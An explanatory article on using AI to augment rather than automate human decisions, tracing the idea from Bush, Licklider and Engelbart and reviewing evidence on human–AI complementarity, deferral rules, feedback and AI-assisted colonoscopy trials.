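# Using AI to help people observe, remember and coordinate while people keep the decisions

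## What does it mean for AI to extend a person and leave the decision with them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can augment a person's decision or automate it. In augmentation, the person still makes the decision and does it better than they would alone. In automation, AI makes the decision or does the task in the person's place. For example, software might mark suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist, who then decides whether to call the patient back. This is augmentation if the marks help the radiologist decide. If the software sends the recall letter itself, that is automation. The program may be the same in both cases, because the difference is in how the work is divided between the person and the software.

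Researchers also call the first approach intelligence amplification, augmented intelligence or human–AI teaming. The idea is older than most of the technology, but it matters more now that organisations use AI in decisions about health, money, safety and schooling. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) complain that organisations often do so without a clear theory of how people and AI should work together.

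Augmentation implies better results, so a tool that leaves a person in charge but makes their decisions worse has failed to augment them. Complementarity is a stricter standard that also requires the person with AI to outperform the AI alone.

### The steps of a decision

Making a decision involves several tasks. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether a patient needs a biopsy, in which a surgeon or radiologist removes a little tissue to test for cancer.

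| Step | In the biopsy case | Under augmentation | Under automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Examine the scan | Doctor looks; AI marks areas she may miss | AI |
| Recall | Bring up earlier scans, family history, similar cases | AI retrieves; doctor checks | AI |
| Connect evidence | Relate growth since the last scan to the patient's history | AI proposes links; doctor tests them | AI |
| Predict | Estimate the chance of cancer | AI estimates; doctor adds what she knows | AI |
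| Compare options | Biopsy now, new scan in six months, or nothing | AI sets out the options; doctor adds or removes some | AI |
| Weigh what matters | Settle how bad a missed cancer is beside a needless biopsy | Doctor and patient | Whoever configured the system, in advance |
| Choose | Order the biopsy or not | Doctor and patient | AI |
| Answer for the result | Explain the choice and take responsibility for it | Doctor | The people who built or adopted the system |

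When software automates a decision, someone still does the weighing, but earlier and for all patients at once, perhaps without noticing that a default setting amounts to a view about missed cancers. Software also cannot take over the last step, bearing the consequences, because an AI system cannot be responsible for harm, though whom the law holds responsible is a separate matter. Whether or not the decision is automated, its consequences fall first on the patient, who must live with them, and then on the doctor, who must answer for them.

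Real systems mix the two columns. Engineers describe the mixtures by where the person stands relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. With a human in the loop, a person must act or approve before the AI's output takes effect, so the biopsy order goes out only after the doctor signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so the order goes out unless the doctor cancels it that day. With the human out of the loop, nobody reviews the individual order before it takes effect, though somebody may look at the statistics afterwards.

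These labels describe who can stop an action and when, but not whether the person decides anything. A doctor who signs forty orders without opening a scan is still "in the loop", even though the AI made the decisions.

### From the memex to the computer clerk

Early proposals for augmentation came from people who had too much information and too little time to work through it. Vannevar Bush directed the American government's wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development and coordinated some six thousand scientists. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) argued that scientists could no longer keep up with published research. His example was Mendel's laws of genetics, which were lost to the world for a generation because Mendel's publication did not reach the few people able to grasp and extend it.

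Bush's remedy was an imaginary desk, the "memex", which would hold a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm. Its owner could tie any two items together to build named trails through the material, then call up a trail years later or copy it for a friend. A physician puzzled by a patient could follow the trail from an earlier, similar case and run through comparable histories. In the table's terms, the memex does the recalling and helps with the connecting. Bush willingly handed repetitive thought to machines, but wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute."

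The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider came to a similar division after recording how he spent his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had used the same measure of noise. He spent several hours converting the figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that he had studied only himself. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he concluded that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work that fills the time between decisions.

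His division of the work was less clear-cut in its details. He also wanted the computer to make elementary evaluations of possible courses of action wherever the statistics allowed, and he expected it to take a "clearly secondary" place in diagnosis and pattern-matching. An AI that reads scans does that kind of pattern-matching, so this part of his division is outdated.

Licklider's account of the alternative has held up better. He observed that the designers of some large computer-centred systems of his day had aimed for full automation and fallen short, leaving operators to do mainly what had proved infeasible to automate. Although these operators were in the loop, they were there "more to help than to be helped". He called such systems semi-automatic and did not count them as partnerships.

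He also conceded, to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, that machines might one day outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he saw partnership as an arrangement for the years before then. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That would leave perhaps fifteen years to use the partnership once engineers had built it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His case for leaving goals and evaluation with people thus rested on what machines could not yet do, so it weakens as machines improve.

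Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a research programme. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined its aim as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and find solutions. He gives the example of an architect working at a three-foot display with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, enters walls and floors, and views the building from the road. The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect, who might well have missed the problem without the clerk, decides what to do about the window.

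Engelbart listed four means by which people extend their basic abilities: artifacts (including computers), language, methodology and training. He wanted to improve the trained person and all four means together, as one system. On that view, a hospital that buys scan-reading software and changes nothing else has addressed only one of the four.

### Sharing attention, memory and reasoning

Gonzalez and colleagues offer a current version of this programme in a framework that synthesises earlier research and presents no new data. The framework draws on the field of collective intelligence, in which researchers study why some groups think better than others. Gonzalez and colleagues treat attention, memory and reasoning as processes that group members carry out together, and ask which parts AI can take on when it joins the group. Co-author Anita Woolley says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework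 Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* that AI should widen what people can notice, remember and reason through, while people provide context, judgement and accountability.

Attention is the work of monitoring a situation and deciding where to look. AI can continuously scan and filter large streams of data and raise alerts without tiring. People miss routine signals when they are tired or overloaded, but they are better at noticing oddities that nobody had planned for. One proposal is for AI to handle routine monitoring and leave ambiguous and novel cases to people. Each alert would also show why the item deserves a look, so that the person can assess it.

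The central concept for memory is the transactive memory system, a group's shared understanding of who knows what and who is responsible for which information. Teams often leave their members' expertise unused. An AI system can store and retrieve past decisions and keep track of who has dealt with what. But it may present outdated or invented material as fact, so people have to check its sources. They also contribute know-how that nobody has written down.

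Reasoning covers the later steps of the table, where the paper proposes using AI as a facilitator and critic. It can ask a team to state its goal, bring out hidden assumptions, generate alternatives, argue the opposite case, or point out that a proposed action conflicts with a stated priority. People make the trade-offs between values and approve consequential decisions. This division is based partly on ability and partly on who can legitimately be held responsible. People can be, unlike AI systems, even though their moral reasoning is, according to the paper, open to bias and pressure.

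A fourth element, called meta-coordination and governance, covers the rules for how the other elements work together: who may make which decisions, when a case goes to a senior person, and what happens when the person and the AI disagree.

One of their examples, loan approval, shows how hard the boundary is to maintain. They suggest that AI can score the risk while human officers decide borderline cases and communicate the decisions. This is augmentation for borderline applicants, but for everyone else the score seems to determine the outcome and the officer only communicates it. Whoever sets the limits of "borderline" determines how many applicants get a human decision, and the applicant and the officer may not know those limits. The paper also uses "human-in-command/on-the-loop" to describe people keeping authority at critical points, a looser use of "on the loop" than the definition above.

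### Prediction and judgement

The framework has no separate step for estimating something unknown, which is where AI has improved most visibly. The economics paper *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) builds its account around this step, interpreting recent advances in AI as improvements in prediction technology. Prediction here means estimating anything unknown, including facts about the present, such as whether a patient has cancer. Judgement means determining the payoffs, which involves deciding what matters and how much, including how bad each kind of error would be.

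In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state of the world. To choose, the person needs to know how likely each state is and what the payoff of the risky action would be in each. Working out the payoffs takes a lot of effort, because somebody has to think through every possible state.

The biopsy example shows how the two fit together. Suppose a needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm, counting pain, worry and expense, and a missed cancer does 19. Assume that a biopsy that finds cancer adds no harm, and neither does leaving a healthy patient alone. Let *p* be the probability of cancer.

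- A biopsy is a mistake only if there is no cancer, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 1.
- Leaving the patient alone is a mistake only if there is a cancer, so its expected cost is *p* × 19.

Biopsy is the better choice when 19*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. More generally, the threshold is the harm of a needless biopsy divided by the sum of the two harms.

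AI can estimate *p* from the scan, but the scan can't determine the 19, which is a judgement of how many times worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If that number were 99, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent, and if it were 9, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent. A patient with a 3 per cent chance of cancer should go home if the number is 19 and have a biopsy if it is 99, and making the 3 per cent estimate more precise would not settle which is right. Gonzalez and colleagues note that some clinicians tolerate false alarms more readily than missed cases, while others do the reverse.

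By the same arithmetic, a judge can be more accurate, in the sense of being right more often, and still have worse judgement. For example, a hundred patients might each have an 8 per cent chance of cancer, with a missed cancer counted as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Answering "no cancer" every time is right for about 92 patients but misses about eight cancers, which is as bad as 152 unnecessary biopsies. Sending all hundred for biopsy is the better rule, even though it is right far less often, because it leads to only about 92 unnecessary biopsies.

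Agrawal and colleagues find that better prediction and human judgement are complements, each raising the value of the other, as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex settings with very many possible states, the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it makes automating the decision possible. If it does, people may decide beforehand how much each outcome is worth and no longer take part in individual cases.

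*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models cognitive tools as substitutes for skill in carrying out a task. It concludes that they always complement "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve something. Whether they complement other judgement depends on the type of tool. In a hospital, a doctor would use opportunity judgment in asking whether a group of patients nobody scans ought to have scans. A tool that reads scans will not prompt that question, which comes before the first row of the table.

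### Where the division gives way

So far the division is tidy: AI supplies the probability and a person supplies the 19. It gives way in two places.

AI can also estimate what people value by applying the threshold formula in reverse. If a hospital's doctors have ordered biopsies whenever the chance of cancer passed 2 per cent, they have acted as though a missed cancer were 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy. A system with access to the records could work that out for the hospital or for each doctor, and it could make a similar guess about a patient from what she has written or chosen before. It could then combine that estimate with the chance of cancer and calculate whether to order a biopsy without anyone's input.

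An estimate of someone's values is still a prediction, and it can be wrong because what people do doesn't always reflect what they value. The doctors may have ordered biopsies at 2 per cent because they feared lawsuits or misread the probabilities. The figure of 49 describes their conduct but doesn't establish that they would defend that weighting if they saw it, or that this patient shares it. Someone still has to adopt a number for her and take responsibility for it. That is a real task, though a smaller one than working out the number. AI can produce a figure, so there must be some other reason for giving this task to a person.

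The other weak point is at the start of the process, in the steps that seem safest to hand over. Bush held that when people reason from facts by settled rules, the only creative part is selecting the data and the procedure. A tool that filters, ranks and retrieves selects data. Suppose scan-reading software shows a doctor only those patients whose chance of cancer is above 10 per cent. She decides the cases she sees, but the software's makers have already decided the rest. They chose the threshold as if a missed cancer were nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. She might have judged it nineteen times as bad, which would put the threshold at 5 per cent.

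Every doctor works from a filtered view, even without software. Licklider had no software ranking his options, yet he found that what he chose to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on what was clerically feasible. It is fair, then, to compare a tool with the narrow, accidental selection that a busy person makes without it. How much of the decision the doctor keeps depends on whether she can see the 10 per cent setting, change it, and open the scans that fall below it.

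## When does a person with AI do better than either alone?

A doctor who can see and change the software's threshold and open any scan still makes the decision herself, but she may not decide better with the software than without it. Researchers test whether the software helps by comparing results against two baselines, and the two comparisons often give opposite answers.

Human gain is how much better a person performs with AI than alone. This is the figure that matters to a hospital where the law or patients require a doctor to decide. A hospital that could let the software decide by itself also needs to know about complementarity, a stricter standard that requires the doctor and software together to outperform both the doctor alone and the software alone. If together they get fewer answers right than the software alone, involving the doctor lowers accuracy and needs some other justification.

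A person can do much better with AI than alone without contributing much. Someone who copies every answer from a more accurate AI will do better than they would alone, but only as well as the AI.

### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It covers 74 papers, selected from 5,126 published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures, so the 106 experiments in these papers yielded 370 comparisons, or "effect sizes".

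The experiments measured performance in different units, such as accuracy, error or quality, so the meta-analysis converts their results to one scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a slight correction for small samples. For example, if people working alone average 70 marks with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.64 means people with AI average about 76.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

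On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect of 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, with an effect of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

That average combines two opposite results. When the person alone was better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with a *g* of +0.46 relative to the person alone. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54), although people still gained 0.74 from working with it, more than the overall average gain.

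Two tasks in one study show how this can happen. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Human gain | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

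The AI helped people more with the hotel reviews, but they would have done even better if they had accepted all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. The pooled figures do not test this hypothesis directly.

The kind of task also made a difference. When people chose from a fixed set of options, a person with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was +0.19, though with only 34 effect sizes its confidence interval included zero. About 85 per cent of the evidence came from tasks with fixed options, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average.

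The results vary so widely that the averages are a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform. The gain of 0.64 over people working alone may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the results for complementarity.

### Newer systems and newer experiments

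Those experiments predate current models, and there was some reason to expect the shortfall to disappear. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI, reports that the meta-analysis showed no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022–23.

Newer evidence does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, using an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, human gain was 0.53. The effect was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) when people with AI were compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, and −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

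The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most of the roughly 450 experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures for this synthesis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so even this synthesis lags behind the systems now in use.

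Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task showed larger gains over the person working alone, and better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone. This differs from the earlier meta-analysis, which had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. The difference is worth following up, but Vaccaro and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for the number, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

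Readers of new experiments also have to check what "synergy" is measured against. In both meta-analyses, it means complementarity. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people and report significant synergy, but they compare people using AI with people working alone. On reasoning tasks, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. These gains are large, but they don't show whether people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone.

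Some evidence suggests that these people did more than copy. Those who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, though not when working alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that people who gained most on items the AI could solve also tended to gain most on items it could not, a pattern that copying would not produce.

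Other recent results are mixed. Brodeur (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams in assessing research*, found that AI-assisted teams did no better than people working without AI. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with help from a language model scored about 10 per cent above the better baseline.

### A hundred scans

Imagine a doctor and an AI who each say whether there is cancer on the same 100 scans, without seeing each other's answers.

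| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Alone, the doctor gets 80 of the 100 scans right and the AI gets 85. They agree on 75 scans, and if agreed answers stand, 70 of those will be right and 5 wrong. The AI is right on 15 of the 25 scans where they disagree, so a doctor who always deferred to it would also score 85. She has to get more than 15 of those 25 right (60 per cent) to beat the AI, and more than 10 (40 per cent) to beat her own unaided score.

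If she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, she would on average get 12 or 13 of them right and finish with 82 or 83. She would show the same pattern as the pooled experiments, a human gain without complementarity, without knowing which answers to trust.

The two accuracy figures do not determine how much the pair could achieve. That also depends on error correlation, meaning how far the doctor and the AI go wrong on the same cases. In the table they share 5 errors, slightly more than the 3 to expect if their errors were unrelated. Here is what happens with more or less overlap when the doctor still scores 80 alone and the AI 85:

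| Both wrong | Disagreements | Doctor right | AI right | Needed to beat the AI | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 15 | 20 | More than 20 of 35 (57%) | 100 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 | More than 15 of 25 (60%) | 95 |
| 12 | 11 | 3 | 8 | More than 8 of 11 (73%) | 88 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Impossible | 85 |

In the bottom row, the doctor makes all of the AI's mistakes and five more. The AI can help her avoid those five, but she can't correct any of its mistakes.

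A more accurate AI is also harder to improve on. Suppose the AI now gets 95 scans right, while the doctor still gets 80 right, including 2 of the 5 that the AI gets wrong. They disagree on 19 scans, and the AI is right on 17 of them. To beat the AI, the doctor must settle at least 18 of the 19 correctly. Suppose she settles 70 per cent of disagreements correctly, which is as good a rate as anyone could hope for in many jobs. With the old AI, she would have scored about 87.5, compared with 85 for the AI alone. With the new one she scores about 91, so her human gain has grown from 7.5 points to about 11, but there is no longer complementarity because the AI alone scores 95. This may be part of the reason why the pooled experiments found the largest human gains where the combination fell short of the AI, and it would apply even if people were no worse at knowing when to trust a better AI.

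### Correcting more than one spoils

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this kind of reasoning into general conditions. For each case they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. If agreed answers stand, the final decision can differ from the AI's only where the person overrides it. Some overrides correct an AI error and others spoil a correct AI answer. The person with AI therefore outperforms the AI exactly when

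AI errors corrected > correct AI answers spoiled.

Similarly, a person with AI does better than the person alone only if they drop more wrong answers than right ones when they switch from their own answer to the AI's. Complementarity requires both this condition and the earlier one for doing better than the AI alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, meeting the earlier condition guarantees this one.

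The paper applies these conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then made a final decision. The last two columns show the number of overrides.

| Clinical task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | AI errors corrected | Correct AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
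| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammatory lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and the AI alone in the last three tasks, where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than clinicians alone, and clinicians improved with its help but remained less accurate than the AI.

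Campagner and colleagues describe those four failures as a "dominance trap". They argue that when an AI has a strong advantage, people can become less willing to correct it, and the corrections needed for the two together to do better than either alone then disappear. They conclude that a better AI does not guarantee a better result, and that designers should preserve an active role for human judgement even when the AI performs well.

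The recorded overrides fit this account poorly. When clinicians in the four failed tasks started with the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer in 1,019 of 1,188 cases, or 86 per cent. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they switched in only 677 of 2,016 cases, or 34 per cent. This underreliance, the rejection of correct AI advice, led to more wrong answers here than deference did. The clinicians who assessed colorectal lesions were much readier to change their minds. They switched in 77 per cent of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI right, but they also gave up 36 per cent of their own right answers when the AI was wrong.

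These clinicians may have been stubborn partly because they had all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. People who see the AI's answer first may make the opposite mistake and check it too little, a tendency called automation bias.

In the X-ray study, orthopaedists sometimes changed their answers even when the AI had agreed with them. They abandoned 16 shared answers that were right and corrected 10 that were wrong, a net loss of 6. They more than made up for this on the other answers, where they corrected the AI's errors 36 more times than they overrode its correct answers. This was the largest of the gains, but it came from seven orthopaedists looking at 12 images. The seven datasets were also not a controlled test of the theory, and in five of them the researchers had simulated the AI.

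In the colitis task, the gain from complementarity was about 1.5 percentage points. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that the usual definition ignores both the size of a gain and the time and attention it takes. They add that nobody can calculate complementarity until the true answers are known. A hospital can therefore use it to assess how a way of working has performed, but a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI on a new patient's scan.

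### When the less accurate pair does less harm

All these comparisons count every mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed cancer in the first hundred scans is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, as before. The doctor corrects 8 of the AI's errors but spoils 10 of its correct answers, so she gets 83 right, compared with the AI's 85. The errors she corrects are one missed cancer and 7 needless biopsies, while the 10 she introduces all lead to needless biopsies. She prevents harm equal to 19 + 7 = 26 needless biopsies and causes 10, so her changes leave patients better off even though they lower accuracy.

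A doctor working with an AI could be right more often than either alone and still do more harm, if the errors they make together are more serious. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that many of the experiments they analyzed used a single measure of accuracy, which can miss this. They say it may be worth including people who reduce rare but very harmful errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average.

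### Why they make different mistakes

A radiologist can correct an AI only if she is sometimes right where it is wrong. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace this to two sources. The first is information, since the AI may have only a scan, while the radiologist can also talk to the patient and read the patient's records. The second is capability, since the two may process the same information differently. For example, an AI can detect tiny variations across large amounts of data, while people can often learn a task from a few examples and reason about causes.

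Hemmer and colleagues ran experiments on two differences between people and AI, in the information they have and in what they are good at. In the first, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and participants who saw its estimate could also look at a photograph of the house. In the second, participants classified images with the help of AI models whose strengths differed from theirs to varying degrees. Hemmer and colleagues report that both differences increased the potential for a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone, and that people realised some of that potential.

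People's information advantage may not last, however. The participants knew something about the house that the AI didn't because nobody had given it the photograph. A current model could examine the photograph too, and a hospital could give its AI the patient's records. The radiologist's only extra information would then be whatever nobody had recorded.

Discussing a case could also help correct some mistakes that the person and the AI both make. In the hundred scans, the 5 that both got wrong stayed wrong because there were only two possible answers and any answer they agreed on was final. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a case with three possible answers, in which a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and the AI finds no tumour. If she sees which regions of the scan the AI relied on and combines that with what she knows of the patient's history, she might reach the correct answer, a benign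 tumour, which neither had proposed.

### Deciding who settles a disagreement

If a hospital sets a rule for settling disagreements between doctor and AI, instead of relying on the doctor's instinct, the rule needs to consider more than how accurate each is overall. Otherwise, it is generally impossible for the two together to do better than either does alone, according to Campagner and colleagues' summary of a 2025 "no free lunch" theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg.

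In the hundred scans, for example, a hospital that knows only that the AI is right 85 per cent of the time and the doctor 80 per cent can't tell which disagreements the doctor is right about. It could always follow the AI and score 85. Following the doctor on a random selection of disagreements would lower the score on average, because she is right on only 10 of the 25. To do better, the hospital needs information about the particular case, such as how confident the AI and the doctor each are, how clear the image is, or whether the AI often fails on that kind of scan.

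A hospital always knows whether the person, the AI or both said "cancer". It could order a biopsy if either did, which catches more cancers but leads to more needless biopsies, or only if both did, which avoids some needless biopsies but misses more cancers. Which rule gives more right answers depends partly on how common the disease is.

Another approach, called learning to defer, trains the AI to recognise which cases to pass to a person. Campagner and colleagues credit Madras, Pitassi and Zemel with the founding work in 2018. Training requires a set of cases with the true answers and a record of how people answered them. The AI is penalised for its own errors on the cases it answers and for the person's errors on the cases it passes on, so it learns to pass on those the person is more likely to get right. If a case is as hard for the person as for the AI, passing it on doesn't help, however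 uncertain the AI is.

Suppose such a system passes 20 of the hundred scans to the doctor. These include 8 of the 10 that only she gets right, but also 3 of the 15 that only the AI gets right. Together they get 85 + 8 − 3 = 90 scans right, more than either gets alone, and the doctor reads only 20.

But the AI decides the other 80, and for those patients this is automation. The doctor is like the loan officers in Gonzalez and colleagues' example, who decided only the borderline applications. The system that picks her 20 scans was also trained on how people used to perform, so it may pass on the wrong ones if she improves, falls out of practice or hands over to a colleague with different strengths. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) places deferral in a wider family of methods that includes triage and training AI to complement the people who use it. Designers who choose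 deferral have to accept that much of the gain may come from people making fewer decisions.

### Learning when to trust the AI

If a person has the final say when she and the AI disagree, she has to learn when to keep her own answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that most experiments have given people no chance to learn this. They note that it is well documented that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements can do better than either alone. The difficulty therefore seems to arise when people have to use the AI's output themselves.

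The team re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 told participants the correct answer after each case. Without those answers, participants could see when the AI disagreed with them but couldn't find out who was right, so they had little basis for trusting it more on some cases than on others.

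Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. The figures below are Hedges' *g* for the person and AI together, compared with whichever did better alone. Each has a 95 per cent credible interval, the range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under their model.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
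| Studies with AI explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations were associated with gains only when people also received feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer look convincing, and people need to see some explanations fail before they can tell good ones from bad. This may also be why explanations made no difference on average in the original meta-analysis, where nearly all results with explanations came from studies without feedback.

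The idea is promising, but the evidence is thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from a small loss to a medium-sized gain. The comparison is also correlational, because none of the studies varied whether people received feedback. Studies that gave feedback may have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

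Case-by-case data from three studies also showed that participants learned over time to go along with a more accurate AI if they had informative signals. This will raise human gain, but it may do less for complementarity, because a participant who learns only that the AI is usually right ends up matching it. To beat it, she has to learn where it is wrong, and an accurate AI makes few errors she can learn from.

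Feedback is harder to arrange in a hospital than in a laboratory. The doctor soon hears the result for each patient she sends for biopsy, but she may hear about patients she sends home only years later, or not at all. Because she sees her false alarms but few of her missed cancers, she could learn to order too few biopsies. To teach her when to overrule the AI, the hospital would also have to follow up the patients she sent home, and show her each outcome beside her first answer and the AI's.

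## Does AI help people observe more?

A doctor can weigh a sign of disease only if she has noticed it. The best evidence on whether AI helps people notice more comes from medical imaging, where researchers have run large randomised trials. These trials assign patients by chance to an examination with or without AI, so differences in results are unlikely to come from differences between the patients.

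### How software marks a polyp

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, usually over several years. The doctor can remove an adenoma during the examination, so a colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) reports that doctors miss about 22 to 26 per cent of adenomas.

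The doctor advances the camera to the far end of the bowel, then withdraws it slowly while she inspects the wall. During the withdrawal, computer-aided detection software trained on images of polyps analyses the live video and highlights areas on her screen that resemble polyps. She looks more closely at each highlighted area and either removes the tissue or ignores the mark. A laboratory then examines any tissue she has removed to identify it.

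Detection software can mark only what the camera shows. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why doctors miss growths. Some growths are visible on the screen but go unnoticed, and the software can help with these. Others stay out of sight because the bowel was not clean, or because the doctor withdrew the camera badly and never exposed part of the wall.

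Other software monitors the doctor's technique. ENDOANGEL, for example, warns her when she withdraws the camera too fast. In a randomised trial, the odds of finding an adenoma were 2.3 times as high with the system as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 3.8), though the average withdrawal time was similar in both groups.

### More polyps, mostly small ones

Most colonoscopy trials measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, AI raised this rate by 20 per cent and cut the share of adenomas missed by 55 per cent. Both figures are relative, so if doctors working alone found adenomas in 40 of every 100 patients, doctors using AI would find them in 48. If doctors working alone missed 24 of every 100 adenomas, those using AI would miss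 about 11.

The two percentages differ partly because the detection rate counts each patient with an adenoma once, however many she has. A doctor who finds a second adenoma in the same patient lowers the miss rate without raising the detection rate.

The extra adenomas are mostly tiny. In one of the trials, with 1,058 patients, the detection rate rose from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent with AI. Doctors with AI found 83 more adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres than doctors without it. They also found 19 more of the larger ones, but chance could explain that difference. Larger adenomas are more dangerous, and doctors are less likely to overlook them even without AI.

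Results also vary a good deal from trial to trial. These six trials come from a list in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*. An advanced adenoma is one that is large or looks abnormal enough under the microscope to carry a higher risk of cancer.

| Patients in the trial | Adenoma found, with AI | Adenoma found, without AI | Advanced adenoma found, with AI | Advanced adenoma found, without AI |
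|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,059 | 39.9% | 32.4% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| 415 | 59.4% | 47.6% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| 370 | 55.1% | 43.8% | 11.6% | 12.1% |
| 658 | 71.4% | 65.4% | No figure | No figure |
| 1,261 | 25.8% | 24.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 769 | 35.9% | 37.2% | No figure | No figure |

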